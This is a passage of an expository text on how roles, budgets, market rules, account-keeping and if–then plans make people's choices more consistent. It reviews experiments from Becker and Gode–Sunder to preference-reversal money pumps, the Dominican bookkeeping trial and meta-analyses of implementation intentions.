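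Later tests have given the theory mixed support. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues compared young adults in 62 countries in 2013 and found that personalities matured earlier where people took on adult roles earlier. But in 2016 Manon van Scheppingen and colleagues compared new parents in Australia with people who had no children, and didn't find the changes the theory predicts. In 2024 Janina Bühler and colleagues pooled 44 studies of events in work and love, and found small trait changes after some events and none after others. Even where traits change, a group's average conscientiousness can rise without its members behaving more consistently. There is stronger evidence that roles make people's behavior steadier while they hold them than that the effect lasts after they leave.

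In the Stanford prison experiment, which once seemed the most dramatic proof of what a role can do, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned college students to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He ended the 1971 experiment after six days because guards were mistreating prisoners. Zimbardo argued that the role and the setting had made ordinary young men cruel, though by his own account only about a third of the guards were cruel. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported from the archives that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel drew attention to a recording in which the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The experiment therefore can't show what a role does without instructions, and office jobs usually come with instructions too, in the form of written procedures.

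### Dividing the variance

To find out how much of an agent's consistency comes from its surroundings, a judge should test the same agent in different situations and repeat each situation several times. The judge should assign the situations, because an agent that chose its own might avoid the ones it handles badly. With two or more agents, the judge can divide the variance in behavior into four parts: lasting differences between agents, differences between situations that affect all agents alike, differences in how agents react to particular situations, and variation when the same agent repeats the same situation.

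Suppose two clerks, Lena and Omar, each process invoices for two weeks with a checklist and two weeks without one. These are their errors per thousand invoices:

| | With checklist | Without checklist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 4 |
| Omar | 3, 5 | 11, 13 | 8 |
| Average | 3.5 | 8.5 | 6 |

The average squared distance of the eight figures from 6 is 13.5. The clerks' averages are each 2 away from 6, which contributes 2² = 4. The averages with and without the checklist are each 2.5 away, which contributes 2.5² = 6.25.

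If the checklist helped both clerks equally, Lena would average 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 errors with it. She actually averages 3, which is 1.5 more, and the other three combinations of clerk and condition are also off by 1.5. Squared, this difference contributes 2.25. Finally, each weekly figure is 1 away from the clerk's average in that condition, which contributes 1.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
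| Clerk | 4 | 30% |
| Checklist | 6.25 | 46% |
| Clerks reacting differently to the checklist | 2.25 | 17% |
| Week to week | 1 | 7% |

An observer who saw the clerks only when they used the checklist would think them almost equally careful. A real test would need many more clerks and weeks, and a correction for chance differences between the averages. It should also vary whether clerks work with or without the checklist first, since those who start with it may remember it afterward.

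The shares also depend on which situations the judge includes. If the second condition were a slightly shorter checklist, the situation's share would shrink, even though the clerks were the same. So the judge should include the situations the agent will face, and at least one without the support.

The size of the differences matters as well as the shares, because a large share of the variance can reflect a small difference. For Omar alone, the checklist accounts for 94 percent of the variance, and he makes eight more errors per thousand without it. For Lena alone, it accounts for 50 percent, but she makes only two more errors per thousand without it.

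## Using money, budgets and markets to discipline choice

Lena and Omar took some care over their invoices, and the checklist made them more careful. But a budget can produce order even among people who take no care. The American economist Gary Becker showed this in a 1962 paper, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, by working out what would happen if shoppers bought at random.

### Random shoppers on a budget

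Suppose a thousand shoppers each have $100 to spend on two goods, A and B, which both cost $1 a unit. Each shopper spends all the money but splits it at random, with every split equally likely. On average they spend half of it on A and buy 50 units. If the price of A rises to $2, they still spend an average of $50 on A, but that now buys only 25 units. In general:

average purchases of A = average share spent on A × budget / price of A

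*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) shows that the splits needn't be equally likely. If shoppers spent an average of 30 percent on A, they would buy 30 units at $1 and 15 at $2. But the proof assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes.

Some of this drop happens because a higher price makes everyone poorer. To remove that effect, Becker imagined giving the shoppers enough extra money to afford their old average purchases, 50 of each good, which now cost $150. They would spend an average of $75 on A and buy 37.5 units, still fewer than 50. He also considered shoppers with the opposite habit, who buy whatever they bought last time if they can. Someone who used to buy 90 of A has to cut back, because $150 buys at most 75, while someone who used to buy 20 of A and 80 of B needs only $120 and can carry on, so average purchases of A fall again.

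The averages hide inconsistent choices by individuals. With $100 to spend both times, one in four shoppers who choose at random would buy more of A at $2 than at $1. With the extra money at the higher price, one in six would buy fewer than 50 of A at the old price and more than 50 at the new one. Those two choices contradict each other in the way Choi and colleagues looked for, because on each trip the shopper could have had the other trip's basket for less. The average baskets are still consistent with each other, and are exactly what a sensible person would buy if they always wanted to spend half their budget on each good. Peck (2018) describes a classroom version in which students can see the group as a whole buy less at higher prices even though some individuals don't.

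Orderly totals are therefore no evidence that anyone in the group is consistent, so researchers have to look at individuals. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, reviewed six experiments that used Becker's random shopper as the alternative to rational choice. Hammond (2012) reports that the share of laboratory participants whose purchases contain no contradictions has ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent, depending on who took part and how researchers tested them.

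Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014), who quotes the line, warns that this holds for how purchases respond to prices, and doesn't show that goods go to the people who value them most. For example, someone who shops at random may buy 100 tins of cat food without owning a cat. The blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes, in a way Becker would have disliked, that economists can explain markets by the limits institutions put on people, without any theory of how people decide.

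The economist Israel Kirzner replied in the same year that Becker hadn't got rid of rationality. Langlois (2009) summarizes the objection in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*: Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them, presumably firms that notice changes and respond sensibly. If shops have too much of A, its price falls only because a shopkeeper sees the full shelves and cuts it. Kirzner was right that a budget doesn't explain where prices come from. But his objection doesn't change the arithmetic, so a budget can still impose order on the purchases of people who take prices as given.

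### Random traders in an auction

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, found that even the price-setting needs very little intelligence. They used a double auction, a market in which buyers can make bids and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and replaced the human traders with simple programs:

1. Each buyer has a private value for the good, and each seller has a private cost of supplying it.
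2. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value. A seller asks for a random amount between its cost and a ceiling, such as $200.
3. If a bid is at least as high as an asking price, the two trade.
4. Otherwise, the programs try again with new random numbers. They remember nothing and don't look for the best deal.

The buyer programs never bid above their value and the seller programs never ask for less than their cost, so none of them can trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder compared them with programs that could trade at any price up to the ceiling, even at a loss.

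To compute efficiency, they added up the gains from all the trades and divided by the largest total that was possible. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price doesn't matter here, because it only moves money from one trader to the other. Imagine a market with two buyers, who value the good at $100 and $60, and two sellers, whose costs are $20 and $150:

| Who trades | Total gain | Efficiency |
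|---|---|---|
| $100 buyer with $20 seller | $80 | 100% |
| $60 buyer with $20 seller | $40 | 50% |
| Everyone | $160 − $170 = −$10 | −12.5% |

With the ban, the $150 seller never sells, because neither buyer can bid that much. The $100 buyer also has an advantage, because it can bid between $60 and $100 and its rival can't. Suppose the $20 seller keeps meeting one of the two buyers at random, with new random numbers each time, until a trade happens. The $100 buyer gets the good about 71 percent of the time, so efficiency averages about 85 percent. Without the ban, everyone trades sooner or later, and the trades lose $10 of value overall.

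In Gode and Sunder's markets, where buyers competed directly, the ban raised efficiency to nearly 100 percent. Sunder's *The importance of structural rationality* describes a market of six buyers and six sellers in which programs trading at random reached about 99 percent, nearly the same as business students trading by hand. Without the ban, the programs traded inefficiently and their prices varied far more. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the programs' high efficiency.

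Sunder attributes much of the market's efficiency to the rules of the auction. If traders must honor their offers and the highest bid wins, random traders will average at least 75 percent efficiency, and this minimum rises to 81 percent if sellers can name prices too. A buyer who values the good much less than the others seldom outbids them, while one who values it almost as much wins more often but with little loss of efficiency. Results like these appealed to Clark and others who think that outcomes depend mostly on structure.

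In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the ban on trading at a loss isn't a market rule. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because the organizers don't know that value. To enforce the ban, they would have to interrogate buyers, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. In their view, Gode and Sunder had built traders that were rational enough to refuse a loss. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation* likewise concludes that the programs are more rational than people had believed, because they improve their position, even though they don't maximize it.

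Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random programs' prices settle near one level. The standard deviation of prices, a measure of their spread, was typically 8.53 with these programs and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with programs that used past bids and trades to estimate which offers others would accept, so stable prices seem to require some learning.

Sunder has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. He now calls the ban on trading at a loss a condition of individual rationality, though one so weak that it is hard to distinguish from the budget limits a market imposes. He also assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". He still says that prices end up near the level economic theory predicts.

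The critics seem right about open markets, where only the trader knows what a good is worth to her. Inside a firm, however, a purchasing department that knows what each part is worth can forbid its clerks, or its software, to pay more. The clerks can then avoid losses without judging value themselves, but someone in the department has to value the parts correctly.

### Taking money from inconsistent people

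Real people have preferences of a kind, and economists have tried to find out whether markets make them more consistent. Many of these tests use preference reversals, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one rejected. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, gives an example with two bets:

- The safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1.
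- The riskier bet has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50.

When offered two bets that are each worth about $3.85 on average, many people choose the safer one but ask for more money to give up the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported this in 1971. They suggested that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics, and failed. In their 1979 study, subjects who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 70 percent of the time when playing for real money, compared with 56 percent when nothing was at stake.

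In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one subject firmly preferred bet B to bet A but priced B at 400 points and A at 550. When pressed to lower the price of A, the subject replied that it "wouldn't be right". The experimenter then suggested a money pump in which someone sells the subject A for 550 points, takes A back in exchange for B, and then buys B for 400, gaining 150 points.

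Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran a money pump with real cash. Their 83 subjects looked at one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and gave a fair price for each. They knew they would have to accept any trade that matched their answers. If a subject's answers were inconsistent, the experimenter took them through one losing cycle of trades and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 subjects gave inconsistent answers, and they needed an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. Only five of those 29 were inconsistent on the second pair, and none were on the third.

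Joyce Berg and colleagues had tested in 1985 whether practice alone could produce this kind of improvement. They asked people about the same six pairs of bets twice, and pumped only some of the people in between. The average number of reversals fell from 2.42 to 1.60 among those they pumped, but only from 1.89 to 1.68 among the rest, so most of the improvement in the pumped group came from losing money.

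Engineers could use this method to train an agent, but it poorly describes how ordinary markets affect people. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that outside the laboratory, obvious money pumps occur mostly in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those with simple rules that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring strangers who make offers on the doorstep.

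### What repeated auctions correct

Loomes and colleagues therefore tested markets in which nobody set out to exploit the traders. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven to buy and sell two bets, a 19 percent chance of £18 and an 81 percent chance of £4. A computer asked each student whether they would trade at various prices, then set the market price at the middle of the group's answers. Students who had offered more than that price bought at the market price, so they gained nothing by understating what they would pay. Each auction ran six times in a row, and at the end everyone chose between the two bets.

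The experiment tracked two inconsistencies, preference reversal and the gap between the prices at which people will sell and buy the same thing.

| Measure | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between selling and buying price, £18 bet | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Gap between selling and buying price, £4 bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Students who reversed, judged by selling prices | 59 | 61 |
| Students who reversed, judged by buying prices | 49 | 53 |

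The table shows the gaps for the traders whose offers set the market price. By the sixth round, those gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. Across all the students, the gap for the £18 bet shrank from £1.46 to £0.53 but didn't disappear. Reversals were as common as before. When measured using selling prices, they were somewhat less lopsided, because fewer students overpriced the £18 bet and more made the opposite mistake.

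A market corrects a mistake only if the mistake costs the trader money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to Priya, but she offers £5 for it. If the market price is £4, she overpays and has a reason to offer less next time. If the price is £2.50, she buys at £2.50, and if it is £6, she doesn't buy. Both outcomes are the same as if she had offered £3, so she learns nothing from them.

This may explain why the two inconsistencies behaved differently. Loomes and colleagues suggest that sellers at first ask for too much out of a habit of haggling, and lose good sales until they drop it. Reversals probably arise because people work out prices and make choices in different ways. A money pump makes people compare their prices with their choices, which the auctions never do, and that would explain why only the money pump reduces reversals.

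### Card dealers and the endowment effect

Many people want more money to give up something than they would have paid for it, an inconsistency that economists call the endowment effect. The economist John List studied it in 2003 at a sports card show, where he could compare people with very different amounts of trading experience. He gave each of 74 dealers and 74 visitors one of two pieces of sports memorabilia and offered to swap it for the other. Because the items were assigned at random, about half the people should have wanted to swap without an endowment effect.

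Forty-five percent of the dealers swapped, compared with 23 percent of the visitors. Experience seemed to account for the difference. Of the 30 visitors who traded most often, 14 swapped, while only three of the other 44 did.

But people who don't mind parting with their things may be more likely to become dealers. List addressed this in a 2011 study by giving trading experience to some people and not others, and found that experience still weakened the endowment effect. This is much stronger evidence that trading changes people, though it doesn't show what they learn from it.

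In 2010, Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard suggested that people might cling to what they have because they are unsure which item they like better, or because they are wary of trading itself, for instance for fear of a bad deal. To separate the two explanations, they made some subjects give up their items in a series of practice exchanges, while others could choose whether to trade. When everyone later had a free choice, the subjects who had been forced to trade no longer clung to what they had.

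If wariness is the cause, the people who most need to learn that swapping is harmless may not learn it in a free market, because they avoid trading. Priya had a chance to discover her mistake because she was making offers. An employer or experimenter who wants to remove this inconsistency may have to require some trades.

### When the consistency doesn't carry over

Traders may learn to be consistent only about the goods they trade, but the evidence on this is mixed. List reported in 2004 that experienced card traders also swapped mugs and chocolate bars more readily than inexperienced ones did, so the consistency they learned seems to transfer to other goods. But he had found in 2002 that even professional dealers could be inconsistent about the goods they knew best, valuing a set of cards less when it included some extra, inferior ones. A tester should therefore vary the kind of inconsistency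 as well as the kind of good.

Consistency may also lapse when there is no market to enforce it, but here the results are more encouraging. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) used money pumps on people who reversed their preferences. They also asked them about hypothetical bets, on which they couldn't lose money, including some about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing on the hypothetical bets too, mainly by lowering their price for the riskier bet. Loomes and colleagues report that in a later study by Cherry and Shogren, just explaining money pumps with made-up examples had a similar effect. A harder test would be to check people's choices weeks later, in a setting that didn't remind them of the experiment.

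The failure that is easiest to miss occurs when people learn what to value from prices. In an auction for a coffee mug, a bidder who isn't sure what the mug is worth may treat the last price as a hint. This can make people look more consistent even if they have learned nothing about their own preferences. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993) studied reversals in repeated auctions, and Loomes and colleagues note that the reversals became less lopsided as the auctions went on. But sellers' asking prices also followed earlier market prices, which in that type of auction come from the low end of the asking prices, so some of the improvement may have come from sellers copying the market.

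Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler showed in 2001 that the type of auction can affect whether the endowment effect seems to fade with practice. They ran repeated auctions for mugs in groups of ten. In one version, the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price. Buyers gradually offered more and sellers asked for less, so the effect seemed to fade. In the other version, the ninth offer set the price, and buyers gradually offered less while sellers asked for more. People in both versions had practice with the same kind of mug, so practice can't have been revealing what the mugs were worth to them.

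Loomes and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the middle offer to set the price. They also looked separately at the traders who set it, since their offers already matched the market price and they had nothing to copy. But a neutral auction can't help if the first price people see is arbitrary. In experiments by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, arbitrary numbers influenced what people would pay, and the influence persisted through repeated markets. People who start from different numbers can each respond sensibly to later price changes and still disagree about what the good is worth. A tester can check for this effect by opening the same market at a high price for one group and a low price for another, then seeing whether their valuations converge.

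## Keeping written records and accounts

Priya learned nothing from the auction when her mistaken offer cost her nothing, but she might have learned from keeping a notebook. If she had written on Monday that the bet was worth £3 to her, she could have noticed on Friday that she was about to offer £5 for it.

Memory is a poor substitute for written records because people revise it without noticing. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Most recalled higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened. People who misremember like this will feel consistent even when they have changed their minds.

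Written records also let people compare choices they made at different times. Someone who chooses the safer bet in the morning and puts a higher price on the riskier one in the afternoon may never notice the reversal, but probably will if both are on one sheet. Other people can check the records too. Wilcox points out that an observer can read a family's financial position directly from its accounts, while neuroscientists can't find anything so plain in a brain.

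### From clay counters to lists

People in the Near East kept records long before they could write. *Tokens and Writing* (2013), by the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, describes how they counted with small clay tokens from about 7500 BC. A cone stood for a measure of grain, so five cones meant five measures. Later tokens could be very specific. Schmandt-Besserat's *An Ancient Token System* includes one that represents a trussed duck.

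By about 3300 BC, people were enclosing tokens in clay envelopes and marking the outside to show what was inside. Basu and Waymire (2020) write in *The Evolution of Double-Entry Bookkeeping* that the two parties to a deal pressed their personal seals into the clay, which helped them make long-term agreements. Neither party could easily change the count afterward. Archaeologists have questioned whether tokens from so many places and periods belonged to one system, but the sealed envelopes are hard to explain as anything except records.

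The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in 1977 that written lists and tables changed how people think. Someone can talk about tomatoes for years without classifying them, but has to classify them when writing separate lists of fruit and vegetables. Writers also feel obliged to fill the empty cells in a table. Readers can turn back a page and find that two statements contradict each other, which listeners can seldom do.

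It is hard to test whether literacy itself makes people reason better, because most people who can read have also been to school. Scribner and Cole, in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the two by studying the Vai of Liberia, who invented their own script. Some Vai learned it from friends and relatives and used it mainly for letters and records. Others learned English at school or Arabic from the Qur'an, and many couldn't read at all. The researchers gave all these groups tasks such as sorting objects, remembering words and solving logic puzzles.

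People who had been to school did better on several tasks, especially when they had to explain their answers. People who could read only Vai did little better at sorting or logic than people who couldn't read. The Vai-only readers did better mostly at skills close to the ones they practiced. For example, they were used to writing to people far away, and they explained a board game more clearly to someone who couldn't see it.

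So learning to write doesn't seem to make a person more logical in general, contrary to what Goody's account would suggest. But Scribner and Cole mostly tested what people could do without their notes. In 1977 they and Goody described a Vai man who kept written records for a Muslim association. His records could have helped the association treat its members consistently even if he was no better at logic puzzles than his neighbors.

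### A double-entry example

A list of goods can show that some grain is missing, but it can't easily show whether the owner is getting richer. Basu and Waymire describe a 7,000-acre Egyptian estate in the third century BC whose manager, Zeno, had each part of the estate record what came in and went out every day. The clerks counted each commodity in its own units, so they couldn't add measures of grain to jars of oil to get a total.

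Italian bankers and merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping from the thirteenth century onward. The bookkeeper records every transaction in money and enters it in at least two accounts, so that this equation always holds:

what the business owns = what it owes + what belongs to the owner

Suppose a trader starts with nothing, buys cloth for 100 on credit, and sells half of it for 70 in cash.

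| | Cash | Stock | Debt | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the cloth | 0 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Sells half of it | +70 | −50 | 0 | +20 |
| Position now | 70 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

The owner sold cloth that had cost him 50 for 70, making a profit of 20. The business now owns 70 + 50 = 120, which equals the debt of 100 plus that profit.

If he looked only in his cash box, he would find 70 and might think he had earned that much. If he spent it all on a feast, he would be left with cloth that cost 50 and a debt of 100. If he spent only 20, he would still have 50 in cash and 50 in cloth to set against the debt. His impression would also change from day to day, because the box is empty after the purchase and holds 70 after the sale. If the creditor then asked for the money, he would be 30 short. A trader who decided how much to spend by looking in the box might be stingy, then extravagant, then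 desperate, although he had made only one profit of 20.

The equation also helps him catch mistakes. If he records the 70 in cash but forgets everything else about the sale, he will seem to own 170, while his debt and profit come to only 100. But if he forgets the whole sale, both sides come to 100 and the books still balance. Like a coherence norm, the equation tests only whether the entries fit one another.

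Even the profit of 20 depends on the unsold cloth being worth what he paid. If he can get only 30 for it, he will have 100 in cash, which is just enough to pay his debt and leaves no profit.

### Whether accounts made merchants rational

The German economist Werner Sombart thought that double-entry bookkeeping had done much to create capitalism. Ryan (2014), in *Did double-entry bookkeeping contribute to economic development, specifically the introduction of capitalism?*, reports his claim that it was "born of the same spirit as the system of Galileo and Newton". The historian Frederick Nussbaum held a similar view and offered a possible reason. A medieval merchant aimed to make a living and could stop when he had one, but once he saw his profit as a sum of money, he could pursue it without limit. The sociologist Max Weber defined a rational capitalist business as one that works out its income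 by keeping books and striking a balance.

If they were right, ledgers gave merchants a goal as well as a way of reaching it. The economic historian Basil Yamey tested this by checking whether merchants balanced their books often enough to know their profits. Ryan recounts that the English accounting writer Richard Dafforne listed only three occasions for balancing the books: when they were full, when the merchant stopped trading, and when he died. Yamey also examined seven sets of double-entry books dated between 1655 and 1774. Three of the owners balanced them every year, three did so irregularly, and one never did in 11 years. Three sets were out of balance, and four left out some assets or debts.

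Yamey used whatever account books he could easily get, so we can't infer from the seven sets what share of merchants balanced their accounts regularly. But the sets show that merchants could trade for years without the total profit figure that was supposed to drive them. Yamey thought most of them knew their business too well to need it. It also wouldn't have helped them decide what to buy next.

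Basu and Waymire reply that merchants could learn more from the profit on each kind of goods. If our trader also sold pepper, separate accounts might show that he made 20 on cloth and lost 5 on pepper. A manual of 1777 recommended such accounts because they taught a merchant "what branches to pursue, and which to decline", but a manual is weak evidence of what merchants did. Basu and Waymire also say that researchers have yet to test their theory, which they could do by comparing laboratory markets with and without double entry.

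In 1991 the sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Wendy Espeland argued that double-entry bookkeeping also served to persuade, because neat, balanced books made a merchant look honest and his profits look fair, even if he never used them to make decisions. But few people saw the books. Denzel notes in *Bookkeeping as a 'key technology' of pre-modern commerce* that merchants kept them secret except when a court needed extracts, and that the Medici Bank made people return all their business papers when a contract ended.

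But merchants did have to satisfy their partners. Denzel describes how they stopped traveling with their goods and instead sent agents abroad, whom they had to supervise from home. They also had to account to investors for profits and losses. This would explain why they tracked debts closely but often neglected to work out a yearly profit. There is therefore stronger historical evidence that account books helped merchants keep their agreements with other people than that the books made them pursue profit more rationally.

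### Records and trust in the laboratory

*Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity* (Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2009) tested whether records help people keep track of one another's conduct. Participants played the investment game, in which one player can send money to another. The experimenter multiplies the amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $10 and the second returns $15 of the resulting $30, both gain, but the second player could also keep all $30.

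Players in the experiment dealt with several partners over many rounds, and only some players could keep records. Nobody had to take notes or follow a set format. The players with records remembered past dealings better, which let them build reputations and coordinate their decisions, and made dealing with strangers much less risky.

A later experiment had the opposite result. In *An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity*, 64 students played a similar game in which each person responded directly to a single partner. Partway through, some of them were allowed to start taking notes and knew that their partners could too. Investors in this group then sent less on average, while investors in the group without notes sent more. Recipients also returned less when notes were allowed.

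The paper's explanation is that people saw the notes as monitoring and became less willing to cooperate for its own sake. The two results are compatible because notes are more useful to someone with many partners, who easily forgets which of them cheated. With only one partner, a person has less to forget and may mostly notice that the partner is keeping a record.

### Teaching shopkeepers to keep accounts

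The best evidence on whether keeping accounts makes people's figures more consistent comes from a field trial in the Dominican Republic. *Keeping It Simple* (Drexler, Fischer and Schoar, 2014) studied 1,193 clients of a bank that lends to small businesses such as food shops and beauty salons. About 90 percent were women. At the start, 45 percent of the owners contradicted themselves when reporting sales and profits, for example by giving higher sales for a bad week than for an average one. The profits they stated were only 60 percent of what their own sales and expense figures implied, probably because they forgot some expenses when asked to list them.

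The researchers randomly divided the owners into three groups. One took a standard accounting course of six weekly classes, which covered daily records, monthly reports and calculating profits. Another took a five-week course in simple rules. Its main rule was to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to leave an IOU whenever money moved between them. At the end of the month, the owner could estimate her profit by counting what was in the business drawer. The third group took no course.

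The researchers interviewed the owners again at least a year later. The table gives the results for those who still had a business, with the effect of each course in percentage points.

| | No course | Accounting course | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 |
| Separates business and personal cash | 71% | 0 | +8 |
| Contradicts herself about sales or profits | 50% | −4 | −9 |

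All three effects of the simple rules were statistically significant, but none of the accounting course's were. The drop in contradictions is the most convincing result, because owners who want to please an interviewer might falsely say they keep records, but they can't easily make up consistent figures.

For many outcomes, the difference between the two courses was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer among owners who had neither finished high school nor taken any earlier financial training. For them, the simple rules reduced contradictions by 10 points, while the accounting course raised them by 2. Trainers also visited half the owners in each course to go over the material again, but this didn't help. The accounting course therefore probably failed because it was too complicated, and more practice wouldn't have fixed it.

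Whether the owners earned more is less certain. Those who learned the simple rules reported higher sales in bad weeks, but they decided for themselves which weeks counted as bad. The gain was also significant only with an adjustment for their sales before the course. Some of it may have come at the expense of competitors, since sales fell slightly at shops near trained owners in the same line of business. Drexler and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier trial by Dean Karlan and Martin Valdivia, where training improved owners' knowledge and reported practices but had mixed effects on sales.

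The trial also doesn't show whether the owners themselves became more consistent, because the second drawer separates the money for them and nobody took it away to see whether they could still keep accurate figures.

### How records go wrong

A record can be accurate when someone writes it and wrong a month later. If moths eat the trader's cloth, his books will still show stock of 50 until he checks the storeroom. He may be more confident in that false figure than in a vague memory. Some of the merchants Yamey studied moved doubtful loans to an account for "desperate debts", so that they wouldn't count on money they were unlikely to get. Engineers who give a language model a notes file also have to guard against too much confidence in outdated records.

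Other errors are deliberate. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined English ambulance services, which the government judged by how often they reached life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspiciously large number of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. A false time of seven minutes and fifty seconds doesn't contradict the other entries, so to catch it somebody has to compare the log with a separate source, such as the time on the caller's phone.

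People who keep honest records can also do harm if they attend only to what they count. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and that some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were sure of meeting the target. Those hospitals pursued a goal very consistently, but the goal was to meet the recorded target rather than to treat patients promptly.

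The trader's books have a similar gap because he doesn't pay himself. They show a profit of 20 whether he spent one day or ten selling the cloth. If he could earn 5 a day working for someone else, he would have given up 50 in wages over ten days of selling, and he would have been better off taking the job. The Dominican course in simple rules dealt with this by teaching owners to pay themselves a fixed salary out of the business drawer.

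## Fixing action in advance with plans, checklists and contracts

People can decide in advance what they will do, so that less depends on what they remember or feel like doing when the time comes. A plan ties an action to a particular moment, a checklist makes people stop and confirm certain steps, and a contract penalizes backing out or makes it impossible. All three mainly help with coherence over time, the kind people lack when they leave the dishes in the sink and regret it the next day.

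### Writing an if–then plan

If Omar, the clerk who made many errors without a checklist, resolved to be more careful, he would still have to work out what to do and when. In the 1990s the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people add to such a goal an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". Omar's plan might be "If I am about to type an invoice total, I will first compare it with the order."

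To write one, a person can go through these steps:

1. Pick a goal they really want to reach.
2. Find the moment when things usually go wrong, and something they will see, hear or feel at that moment.
3. Choose an action they can start immediately.
4. Join the two in one if–then sentence and rehearse it.

Most bad plans fail at the second or third step. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the example "If I have time, then I will study", which leaves the person to decide whether they have time. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, don't count "going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" as an if–then plan either. There may be nothing at 6pm to catch the runner's attention, and the runner may also forget to prepare for the run.

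*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes that could make such plans work. First, the situation in the "if" part becomes easy to bring to mind, so the person notices it more quickly. Second, the person forms a strong link in memory between the situation and the action, so noticing the situation prompts the action without a fresh decision. If this is right, Omar has deliberately given himself an if–then pattern like those Mischel and Shoda observed in children at summer camp.

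Laboratory evidence supports this account. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) found that people with a plan acted immediately when the opportunity they had chosen came up. Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) gave people a demanding task while they waited for a cue. Those with an if–then plan still responded to the cue faster than those with only a goal, and did no worse on the task. The extra work should have slowed them down if they had been stopping to deliberate.

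### How much plans help

Researchers usually report the benefit of making a plan as an effect size, d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found an average d of 0.65. Most of the comparison groups already had the same goal, so this was the benefit of adding a plan.

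The estimate has since fallen. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found benefits for thoughts and feelings as well as actions. The Behavioral Scientist reports an average effect of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behavior alone. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and one statistical correction for this lowered the overall figure to 0.15, though another gave 0.35.

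To see what these numbers mean, suppose half of the people without a plan reach their goal. If success depends on a score that follows a bell curve, a plan would raise the share as follows:

| Estimate | d | Share who succeed with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, 94 tests | 0.65 | 74% |
| 2025, 642 tests | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2025, behavior only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 2025, stricter correction for missing studies | 0.15 | 56% |

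Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects when they had a true if–then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted the goal. Yu-kai Chou's *Implementation Intentions* reports effect sizes of 0.43 for if–then plans against 0.29 for others, and 0.45 with rehearsal against 0.33 without. These figures compare different studies, which may also differ in other ways. Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that the reviewers counted a plan as if–then only if they could find its wording, so the 0.43 comes largely from laboratory studies in which researchers gave people a ready-made plan.

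Melum and Martiny-Huenger found that people who used strict if–then plans to eat more fruit and vegetables ate 0.29 more portions a day. But the 2,399 participants reported their own eating, and writing a plan to eat more fruit may make people more likely to remember eating it. *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change*, a much larger review by Crawshaw, Squires and colleagues, covered 266 trials and 369,930 people, and found effect sizes between 0.19 and 0.37 in self-reports. Fewer trials measured behavior objectively, but those gave similar results. So plans probably help, but only roughly half as much as psychologists believed in 2006, or less.

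### Planning prompts in large field trials

An employer or health service can't work out a good plan with each person, but it can add a line to a letter asking people to write one. Researchers call this a planning prompt.

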